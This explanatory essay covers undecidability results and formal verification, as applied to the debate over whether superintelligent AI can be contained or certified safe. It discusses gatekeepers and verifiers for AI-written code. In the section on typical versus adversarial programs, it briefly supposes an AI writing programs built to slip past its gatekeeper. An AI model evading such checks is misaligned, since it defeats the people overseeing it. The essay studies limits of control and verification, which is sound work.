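# Proving particular programs safe and designing AI systems to behave predictably

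## Programs, their properties and the limits of deciding them

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded from this limit that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disagreed. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepted the theorems but argued that people can still reason about individual programs and can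 design AI systems to behave predictably.

### Programs as data

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which the English mathematician Alan Turing introduced in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), before electronic computers existed. He based it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. At every step it reads one square. A fixed table then determines, from what it reads and its current state, what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. The table is the program, and the tape's initial contents are the input. One of Turing's first examples has four states and prints 010101… forever.

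Turing also showed how to write any such table as a single whole number. This turns programs into data, so one program can take another's number as its input and then examine or run that program. A universal machine is a program that can run any other program in this way, as an interpreter does on an ordinary computer.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but can't in general show that it runs forever, because a program that is still running after a week might stop the next day. No algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every program and every input. Mathematicians call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly.

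The shortest well-known proof comes from the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who had heard one from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgot the details. Strachey (1965) published a version of a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Suppose that someone has written a perfect tester T, which takes any program and always returns either "stops" or "runs forever", correctly. Then anyone can write the following program P, which applies T to P itself:

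```
P:   if T(P) returns "stops", go back to the beginning
     otherwise, stop
```

If T returns "stops" for P, then P loops forever. If T returns "runs forever", then P stops at once. T is wrong about P in both cases, so the perfect tester cannot exist.

Numbering programs makes it legitimate for a program to refer to itself, because it can take its own number as input. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) sketches a version in which a program H takes a number x, works out whether program number x stops on input x, and then does the opposite. Running H on its own number leads to the same contradiction, since H would stop exactly when it doesn't.

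For any real tester T, the proof constructs a particular program P on which T fails. Anyone who knows what T does with P also knows what P does. If T returns "stops", P runs forever. If T hangs on P, P hangs too, because it never gets past its first line. A different tester could handle P correctly, but it would fail on some other program.

Real computers have finite memory, and halting is decidable for deterministic machines with finite memory. Such a machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. This is of little practical help, because a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number about three hundred thousand digits long, which is far too many to go through in practice.

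### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over the class of all programs. A semantic property concerns what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written. Two programs that return the same output for every input therefore share all their semantic properties, even if their texts are quite different.

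The proof can use reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could tell whether any given program returns the square of its input. Let A be an arbitrary program and i an input. We can write a program N that takes a number n, runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns n². If A stops on i, N squares every number it receives; otherwise, N never returns anything. Applying D to the text of N would therefore reveal whether A stops on i, without anyone having to run N. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, D cannot exist.

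Any program that has the property in question can replace the squaring step, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

The theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text. An algorithm can count the characters in a program, or check whether it contains a certain instruction, by reading it. Some facts about how a program runs are also decidable. An algorithm can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. Other facts about runs are as hard to decide as halting. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook on tools that examine programs without running them, gives the example of a program that sets a variable to 17, runs an arbitrary Turing machine, then sets the variable to 18. The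 variable keeps the value 17 if and only if the Turing machine never stops.

### Safety properties

What a program does while it runs matters when it controls a lift or a telephone exchange, so a table of inputs and outputs describes such a program poorly. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the requirements on such programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In Lamport's worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. One safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. A liveness property would be that every message is eventually collected.

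Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also outside P. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable step, and nothing later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation in P, so the good event can still happen after any finite number of steps.

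The distinction between safety and liveness does not always match ordinary language. "The program eventually replies" is a liveness property, but "the program replies within ten seconds" is a safety property, because once ten seconds have passed without a reply, nothing that happens later can correct the failure. Many requirements combine the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a program to be fully correct, for instance, it must never stop with a wrong result, and it must eventually stop. Safety alone is a weak requirement, since a program that does nothing satisfies many safety properties.

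Safety properties are undecidable in general. Møller and Schwartzbach consider programs with a special fail state and ask whether any input leads there. No algorithm can answer this correctly for all programs, even if it only has to handle programs that stop on every input. Given a program A and an input i, we can build a program that reads an input of length w, runs A on i for at most w steps, enters the fail state if A has stopped by then, and otherwise finishes normally. This new program always stops, and some input makes it fail exactly when A stops on i. An algorithm that could decide whether such programs ever fail would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

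If people can recognise the bad event when it occurs, though, a search will eventually expose every unsafe program. The search runs the program on the first N inputs for N steps each, then raises N and starts again. If the program is safe, the search runs forever, and no algorithm can confirm in general that it will never find anything.

### Verifiers that may answer "cannot tell"

A verifier is a program that checks other programs against a specification. It is sound if it never approves a program that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every program that satisfies the specification. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

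If a safety property is undecidable, no verifier can be both sound (approving only safe programs) and complete (eventually approving every safe program). If one were both, it could be run alongside a search for violations. The verifier would eventually approve every safe program, and the search would eventually find the bad event in every unsafe one. Together they would decide the property for all programs, contradicting its undecidability.

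Program analysis tools usually keep soundness, give up completeness, and allow a third answer. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every program, but it allows one that can also answer "maybe" and is right whenever it answers "yes" or "no". Møller and Schwartzbach point out that a tool that always answered "maybe" would be sound but useless. Engineers therefore try to make tools give definite answers as often as possible with a reasonable amount of computation, and Møller and Schwartzbach report that this is often achievable for most realistic programs. The theorem sets no minimum on how many of the programs people actually write must get the answer "maybe".

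A better verification tool is always possible, which people in the field call the full employment theorem for designers of program analysis. A sound verifier for an undecidable safety property must fail to approve some safe program. Adding that program to a list of exceptions produces a verifier that is still sound and approves one more program.

The lecture slides *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* describe sound analyses as catching every violation but possibly raising false alarms about harmless code, and complete analyses as reporting only real violations but possibly missing some. Møller and Schwartzbach note that people also call an automated testing tool "sound" when all the errors it reports are genuine, even if it misses others. They add that many modern analysers for real programming languages sacrifice some soundness for precision and speed. A tool's approval is therefore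 a guarantee only if the tool is sound in the sense of catching every violation.

### No method for all programs, or a program beyond all methods

Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- For every method, there is a program on which it fails.
- There is a program on which every method fails.

They differ in the order of the quantifiers "every" and "there is". Every bus has a driver, but it doesn't follow that one driver drives every bus. Turing and Rice proved that every general method fails on some program, not that a single program defeats every method. If "method" means an algorithm that returns the right answer, no program defeats every method. Poonen observes that for a single yes-or-no question, some algorithm outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one. Either "print yes" or "print no" will do. The same goes for any finite list of questions, so only an infinite family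 of questions can be undecidable. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, gives the argument for ν questions. They have 2^ν possible lists of answers, each list has a program that prints it, and one of those programs is right.

A program that merely happens to print the right answer gives no reason to believe it. In mathematics such a reason means a proof, and proofs have limits too. Poonen shows that if a computer can list a system's axioms, and the system proves only true statements about programs, then for infinitely many instances of an undecidable problem it can prove neither the answer nor its opposite. If there were only finitely many such instances, an algorithm could look those up in a table and settle every other instance by searching through all possible proofs. So for any such system, there are programs that run forever although the axioms do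 not suffice to prove it. Which programs these are depends on the axioms, and a stronger system can prove some of what a weaker one cannot. The argument does not produce a single program that every such system fails to settle.

Turing had already drawn a similar distinction in 1936. He showed that no machine can compute the whole sequence whose nth digit records whether machine number n goes on printing digits forever. Yet as far as anyone then knew, he wrote, any chosen number of its digits might be calculable, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, getting more would require an essentially new method. Rice made the point in passing, just after the main theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

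Neither remark means that someone will find a method for a particular program. Møller and Schwartzbach give a loop of a few lines that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1. In 1937 the mathematician Lothar Collatz conjectured that this loop stops for every starting number. By 2020 people had checked every number up to 2^68 and still had no proof. Another of their examples has no loop. It reads three whole numbers and tests whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether any input passes the test was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when more than a million hours of computing produced an answer. The question was hard, but the undecidability theorems had never ruled out answering it.

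CSER makes the same point about quantifiers with a comparison to mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The comparison is logically sound, but it leaves open whether a given program is more like Pythagoras' theorem or more like the Collatz loop. That depends a good deal on whether its programmers set out to make it easy to reason about.

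## The case that AI safety cannot be decided

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI could not be one of the programs that are easy to reason about. They assume, for the sake of argument, that engineers could write a perfectly reliable set of rules, in a precise programming language, to keep an AI from harming people, and that they could isolate the AI perfectly while experts tested it. The experts would still have to establish that the AI was harmless before letting it out, and the main theorem concerns that step.

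### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks or allows the run. Harm must return a result in finite time for every program and input, and computing that result must not harm anyone.

To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program of two lines. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine:

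```
HaltHarm(T, I):   run T on I
                  HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any explicit routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. The machine T has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody. People are harmed only if the second line runs, which happens exactly when T stops on I. If Harm existed, we could apply it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I) to find out whether T stops on I, for any T and I. No algorithm can do that, so Harm cannot exist. Their Theorem 1 therefore states that the harming problem is undecidable.

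The reasoning is the same as in the reduction with the squaring program, and it is correct. It assumes only that some finite routine counts as harmful and that a computation sealed off from the world counts as harmless. The problem would still be undecidable even if philosophers settled every dispute about what harm is.

Because Harm is impossible, Control is too. If Control always reached a decision and allowed exactly the harmless runs, anyone could work out Harm's answer from what Control did. The argument depends on requiring Control to allow every harmless run, because a Control that blocks everything is easy to write and protects everyone. Alfonseca and colleagues consider this option in the form of an AI shut inside a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals). They object that people would then lose the enormous benefits they might want from such an AI.

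Theorem 1 is about programs in general. Getting from there to superintelligence takes a further premise, Assumption 2, which has three parts:

- The AI's program R can simulate a universal machine.
- Its input D, the state of the world, includes every input that a universal machine can run.
- The language of R contains at least one operation that harms humans.

Alfonseca and colleagues justify the assumption by the arbitrary complexity of both the program and the world. They also cite Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. They then conclude in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve an arbitrary instance of it. The theorem is mathematics, but everything the corollary adds about AI comes from Assumption 2, a claim about what a superintelligent machine would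 be like.

### One program is enough

Undecidability can arise from a single program if it receives a variety of inputs. A theorem about all programs may therefore be relevant to a laboratory that has only one program to check before it switches on an AI, although CSER's reply begins from roughly the thought that it may not be.

A universal program U takes as input a description y of some program, followed by an input z for that program. U runs y on z and stops exactly when y would stop. If an algorithm E could tell, for every input, whether U stops, we could find out whether any program y stops on any input z by giving E the combined input. That would solve the halting problem, so E cannot exist, even though it would only have to handle the single program U.

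This is standard material in computer science. Lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin define the halting problem in one equation, as the set of inputs on which the universal machine U halts. Columbia University's *COMS W3261 CS Theory* writes H(M) for the set of inputs on which a machine M halts. Deciding H(M) is trivial if M halts on every input, but impossible if M is universal. Saarland University's *Halting problem for a fixed, universal, single-tape, binary Turing machine (HaltUTM)* defines the problem in Coq, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It builds one particular machine by translating a program for a simpler kind of computer into a Turing machine, then reducing the tapes to one and the alphabet to two symbols. In the resulting halting problem, only the initial contents of the tape vary.

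Alfonseca and colleagues describe their theorem as a result about arbitrary programs, but their proof establishes a stronger version. It applies Harm to only one program, HaltHarm, and varies the input pair (T, I), so the problem remains undecidable even if we only check HaltHarm.

Sorting HaltHarm's inputs into harmful and harmless ones remains undecidable. The single question of whether HaltHarm is harmless on every input can be answered. It isn't, because T might be a machine that stops at once. An engineer responsible for HaltHarm therefore can't truthfully guarantee that it is always harmless, and can't correctly screen every input either. The operators of any AI that has the power to do harm and will run whatever program its input describes are in the same position. To avoid this problem, they need a program with some further feature that makes it tractable, which they don't get just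 by choosing one particular program.

### Why formal verification might not help

Alfonseca and colleagues describe formal program verification as a fruitful field that grew out of reduced versions of undecidable problems, and mention its use in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But they object that it succeeds by restricting the programs and inputs it handles. A superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if people want help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and conclude that available verification techniques are "unusable at this grand scale".

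This part of the case is a judgement about engineering. The point about languages is weak, since a program that squares a number is easy to verify whatever language it is written in. The point about inputs is stronger, because the designers of a train scheduler can list the tracks, trains and signals that matter, but nobody has a comparable list for a machine whose task is to end poverty.

They also invoke Rice's theorem to argue that people might not even know when superintelligence had arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property of programs. Their wording is too broad, because they apply the theorem to every non-trivial property when it covers only semantic ones. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

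Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate answers may be possible. In the best case, they write, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. They point out that people already live with this kind of uncertainty when they open an app on a phone, since nobody has proved that doing so won't set off a chain of events that ends with the transmission of missile launch codes. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because assumptions about a system's future behaviour are harder to defend if it keeps learning.

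An error rate is an average over some collection of programs or inputs. A tiny average error is little evidence about one particular machine, and no evidence about an input that someone has chosen because it is hard. But the theorem doesn't determine which way the errors go. A sound verifier answers "cannot tell" whenever it fails, so its failures exclude useful programs but don't let harmful ones through.

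The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, told the public more simply that controlling a superintelligent AI would be fundamentally impossible. Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, explains in it that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, leaving people unable to tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. He concludes that this makes the algorithm unusable. That is true if the operators need an answer every time, but if they keep the AI switched off until the algorithm finds it safe, an endless analysis only prevents them from using the AI.

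### What finite evidence can establish

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers whether safety would be easier to check if a precise rule replaced the vague idea of "harm". In its scenario, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper must approve each one before it runs. The rule forbids one specified operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. The gatekeeper knows the rule exactly, can read the code and has unlimited time, but must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

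If a program violates the rule "never open the safe", the number of steps it takes to open the safe is a certificate of the violation. Anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. No system of certificates covers all the programs that obey the rule and only those, because it would amount to a verifier that is both sound and complete.

Pérez-Acle shows that two other reasonable rules are worse, because neither compliance nor violation always has a certificate. The first, confidentiality, requires a program's published report to be the same whichever of two secrets the program received. Two reports that differ at some position prove a leak. But if one report breaks off earlier than the other, it may be unfinished, and no finite wait can show in general that it is complete. The second rule requires the program to eventually answer every request. Any finite record covers only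 finitely many requests, and a request without an answer so far may still get one.

It is also easy to construct a safe program that a sound rulebook misses. Given any sound system of certificates for safety, Pérez-Acle constructs a program q that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the system certified q, q would find the certificate and open the safe, so a sound system can't certify it. q therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the system misses. It consists of the code that checks the certificates plus a wrapper of fixed length. The wrapper was about 940 characters long in tests with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Adding q to the list of approved programs creates a new system, and the same construction then produces another safe program that the new system misses.

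Less contrived programs also cause trouble. Pérez-Acle's plainest example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Like the Collatz loop, the program is short and readable, and a proof of the conjecture would prove it safe.

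### Finite machines and limited time

Every real computer has finite memory, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle. Defenders of the impossibility view can answer with a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns whether statements in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, are true in finite structures, which can represent a finite computer and its surroundings. An exhaustive search can decide whether a statement is true in one given finite structure, but the theorem shows that its truth in all finite structures is undecidable. A search will eventually find a structure in which the statement is false if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm in general that there is none. On this argument, a safety certificate for one hardware configuration does not extend to the next, and no general procedure can certify all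 configurations at once.

Even a single configuration may be impractical to check. Chess is finite, but it has about 10^44 positions. For specification languages with unrestricted recursion, checking a requirement against a finite structure is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory (memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). Computer scientists generally expect such problems to need more than polynomial time.

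These theorems are sound, but how they apply to AI depends on how much the verifier has to cover. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about a procedure that must handle every statement of first-order logic. A single requirement may well have a proof that covers machines of all sizes. For example, programmers prove that a sorting algorithm works on lists of any length. The claim that finite hardware does not make verification possible is therefore correct for a universal verifier, but it leaves open whether a particular requirement can be verified for a particular design.

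Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, makes the limit on time central. The subject is the certification of AI systems as aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the objectives people intended. The first version, from March 2026, states that no verification procedure can combine these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** its verdict covers every possible input.
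- **Tractability:** it runs in polynomial time.

Any two of them are compatible, but Agarwal derives a conflict among all of them from three barriers. Verifying a neural network over all its inputs is computationally hard, a system's behaviour does not reveal its internal goals, and a finite amount of evidence cannot settle a property that covers infinitely many inputs. The second barrier matters only if alignment is defined by what goes on inside the system. Pérez-Acle instead forbids certain outputs, which does not require identifying the system's goals.

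The revised version replaces generality with completeness and keeps two barriers, which Agarwal calls independent. The semantic barrier is that no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time. The statistical barrier is that no sound verifier that runs in polynomial time can be complete. These are logically the same statement, since each rules out having all three properties at once, but the reasons behind them differ. The semantic barrier comes from the computation needed to analyse the system, and the statistical barrier comes from the limits of sampling its behaviour. A verifier that analyses a network's internal numbers does more than sample, so it faces only the semantic barrier.

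The result's strength depends on the class of systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises Agarwal as showing that verification over the full input domain is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures and NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only on the standard assumption that P differs from NP, and it still allows exact methods that are sometimes slow. Agarwal agrees that exact solvers are practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers.

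Agarwal also reports an experiment in which a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units learned to keep its output at 0.5 or above whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal then applied interval bound propagation, a sound method that passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer to compute a guaranteed minimum for the output. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the intended area but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole area, the guaranteed minimum was only 0.0002.

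Agarwal presents this as empirical confirmation of the theorem, but it is weak evidence. Interval bounds are crude by design, and exact solvers can easily handle a network this small. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case no sound method should have certified the whole area.

More usefully, Agarwal asks anyone who publishes a safety claim to state which of the three properties the evidence lacks, and which inputs and specification it covers. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts that the figure accurately describes OpenAI's internal tests but notes that it sets no bound on the model's behavior outside them.

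### Doubts about the verifier

A different argument would apply even if every question about programs were decidable. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) points out that whoever checks a proof can make mistakes. A second checker can check the first, and a third can check the second, but the chain usually ends with a human whose workings nobody can verify. More checking makes a proof more likely to be correct, but never certain to be. Yampolskiy calls this limit unverifiability, applies it to mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents, and concludes that for AI "100% accurate verification is not possible, even in theory". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats much of the passage and lists unverifiability among several limits on human control of AI.

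Yampolskiy also conjectures, about AI specifically, that the more generally capable a system is, the less likely it is to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. In support, Yampolskiy quotes the verification researcher Gerwin Klein, who said that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. This is true if the system's behaviour may be unexpected in every respect, but a chess program whose every move surprises its author can still make only legal moves.

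Yampolskiy offers a survey of the literature and a philosophical argument, not a theorem about a defined class of systems. The argument applies to every proof, including those of Turing's theorem and Theorem 1 of Alfonseca and colleagues. Yampolskiy concedes this in the acknowledgements, remarking that the paper's own argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". Yampolskiy is right to warn against treating a proof as an absolute guarantee. But the argument gives no reason to think that proofs about AI are less trustworthy than other proofs, and the doubt it raises may be very small when many independent checkers agree.

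### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, grants that the computational results are "general worst-case results". They limit the prospect of a general procedure that certifies alignment across open-ended conditions, but they don't imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify.

A problem can be far harder in the worst case than in the usual case. Mathematicians have constructed universal machines that run forever on all but a vanishing share of their inputs. No algorithm can correctly predict whether such a machine will stop on every input, but always answering "it never stops" will almost always be right.

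Pérez-Acle applied sound methods to all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. The methods gave a definite verdict on safety for 98.2% of them, and none of the verdicts was wrong. Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the safety rule within a few steps. Among the 24-instruction programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle to deciding safety comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

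That finding is of limited reassurance about AI, because random sequences of two dozen instructions bear little resemblance to an AI system or to the code an AI might write. Pérez-Acle warns against reading the figures as estimates for deployed agents. The hard cases in the proofs are programs built to defeat a checker, and an AI trying to get a program past its gatekeeper would have a reason to write one.

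## The case for reasoning about selected programs

Programs that defeat a checker matter less if people can choose which programs to run, and CSER based its reply on this point. CSER published the reply on 25 February 2021, when many popular accounts were presenting Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER observed that if this were true, it would make little sense to keep putting resources into formal verification or AI safety research.

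### What CSER claims and concedes

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. CSER's simplest example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads it can predict everything it will do. Engineers predict some consequences of far larger programs every day, and CSER mentions that verification researchers have even guaranteed that an operating system was implemented correctly.

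One of the reply's co-authors was blunter in a comment on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a forum post about whether one AI could learn anything from another's source code. The co-author wrote that such reasoning "proves too much", since it implies that nobody can show any property of any program.

This is a fair objection to the popular accounts, but Alfonseca and colleagues made a narrower claim. They explain in their glossary that people can still predict whether some programs halt, despite the halting theorem. Their argument depends on the further assumption that a superintelligent AI must be able to run any program. CSER also rejects that assumption, but choosing a single program is not enough to answer the argument, because HaltHarm is also a single program. CSER needs single programs that accept infinitely many inputs and still have manageable proofs.

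CSER argues only that predicting a program's consequences is not computationally impossible. It concedes that AI systems may still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. The dispute is then about how often people can find the proofs they need. CSER is optimistic about this, and writes that it takes deliberate effort to produce a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

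### A proof that covers every input

Consider a pump that gives a patient a drug on request. The specification is that it never gives more than 50 units in a day. Its controller starts afresh each midnight and runs the following program, where r is a whole number:

```
total = 0
repeat until midnight:
    receive a request for r units
    if r >= 0 and total + r <= 50:
        total = total + r
        give r units
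    otherwise, refuse
```

If requests for 30, 15, 10 and 5 units arrive in that order, the controller grants 30 and 15, refuses 10 because the total would reach 55, and grants 5, which brings the total to exactly 50. Tests like this cannot establish the limit, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of requests. An invariant can. It is a statement that is true when the program starts and stays true after every step, and here a step is one pass through the loop. The invariant is:

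> total equals the number of units given today, and total is at most 50.

The proof has two parts:

- **Start:** total is 0 and the pump has given nothing, so the statement is true.
- **Step:** suppose the statement is true when a request arrives. If the controller refuses, nothing changes. If it grants the request, then total + r is at most 50, because the program has just tested that. Both total and the amount given rise by r, so they remain equal and at most 50.

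By induction, the statement is true after every request in every possible sequence. The limit also holds during a pass, because the program raises total before it starts the pump.

The invariant needs both halves. "Total is at most 50" is true, but it only describes a number in the controller's memory. The other half connects that number to the drug.

An attempted proof can also expose a mistake. Suppose the programmer had left out the test r >= 0. The proof would fail at the claim that both quantities rise by r, because a pump can't give −20 units. A request for −20 would lower total from 50 to 30 without taking anything out of the patient. The controller would then grant another 20 units, and the patient would receive 70 in all.

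Another mistake, easier to miss, is that the proof treats total and r as ordinary whole numbers. Many computers store such numbers in 32 bits, and a sum above 2,147,483,647 can then wrap round and become negative. If total is 50, a request for 2,147,483,647 units would then pass the test. Writing the test as r <= 50 - total avoids the problem because no number in that calculation can grow too large.

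The proof assumes nothing about who sends the requests, so it is equally valid for a nurse, a broken keypad or an AI more capable than any person. HaltHarm has no comparable proof because it runs whatever program it receives and then does harm without checking anything, whereas the pump controller checks the one quantity that matters before every dose.

### Proving that a loop stops

The invariant does not show that the controller ever finishes giving a dose. Suppose "give r units" stands for this loop:

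```
left = r
while left > 0:
    pump one unit
    left = left - 1
```

The value of `left` is a whole number that falls by 1 on every pass, and the loop ends when it reaches 0, so the loop stops after exactly `r` passes. The general method for proving that a loop stops is to find a whole-number quantity that never drops below zero and falls on every pass, since such a quantity cannot keep falling forever.

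Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers keeps replacing the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b. From (48, 18) it goes to (18, 12), then (12, 6), then (6, 0), and the answer is 6. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the second number falls at every step, though not necessarily by the same amount, and the method stops for every pair of positive whole numbers.

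The Collatz loop has no known proof of this kind. Starting from 27, its value climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 only after 111 steps. The value doesn't fall on every pass, and nobody has found another quantity that provably does. The number of steps remaining would work only if someone had already proved that it is finite.

Some programming languages accept only programs that halt. Another commenter on the forum post points out that any program that passes the type checker in Coq, the proof language mentioned earlier, will halt. But the checker also rejects some programs that would halt.

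Someone still has to find the invariant or the falling quantity, and no algorithm can do so for every program, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. A safe program always has a strong enough invariant, namely that the program is in a state it can reach from its start. This invariant helps only if people can describe those states in a form they can check.

### Finding invariants automatically

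Large programs contain too many loops for people to write every invariant by hand. Abstract interpretation, which the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, finds many of these invariants automatically. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves.

Intervals are the simplest such descriptions. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15. One calculation covers every possible x. The computed range includes every value that can occur, so the program can never produce a dangerous value that lies outside the range.

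The range may also include values that never occur. When the method subtracts one interval from another, the lower bound of the result is the first interval's minimum minus the second's maximum, and the upper bound is the first's maximum minus the second's minimum. For x − x, with x between 0 and 10, this gives a range from −10 to 10, although the answer is always 0. If a program divides by x − x + 1, the analysis computes a range from −9 to 11 for the divisor and warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm because the divisor is always 1.

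The pump controller sets off a false alarm for much the same reason. At the start, total lies in the range 0 to 0, and after one pass it lies between 0 and 50. On the next pass, the test total + r <= 50 limits total and r to between 0 and 50 each. A simple analyser stores only those two ranges and discards the fact that their sum is at most 50. It then adds the ranges and gets 0 to 100 for the new total. Further passes don't change this, so the analyser warns that total might reach 100.

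A more elaborate analyser could also store limits on the sum of two variables, which takes more computation. Alternatively, the programmer can put total + r into a new variable, test that variable, and copy it into total if it passes. Even simple interval analysis then finds the range 0 to 50 after one pass and the same range after the next. This gives half of the invariant without human help, but not the other half, that total equals the amount given, because intervals cannot relate two quantities.

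Astrée, an analyser for C programs, is the best-known industrial use of the method. Patrick Cousot's team built it at the École normale supérieure in Paris to look for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow, and reads past the end of an array. The team reported that in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained no such errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC. False alarms had been the main obstacle. The team's original analyser raised 1,200 of them on this kind of software, and they cut the number to 11 by adding descriptions better suited to flight control, including one for digital filters.

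Astrée is good evidence that proofs can extend to programs much too long for a person to check line by line. It also fits the remark by Alfonseca and colleagues that verification succeeds on restricted programs, since flight software of this kind uses no recursion and does not request more memory as it runs. The proof shows only that the program has no run-time errors, and such a program can still steer an aircraft in the wrong direction.

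### Five-state machines

Engineers who write flight software want it to be predictable. Programs that nobody designed are a harder test, and the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, supplies many of them. In it, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape.

No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. Anyone who knew S(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable. To establish S(5), someone therefore has to sort all five-state machines into those that stop and those that run forever.

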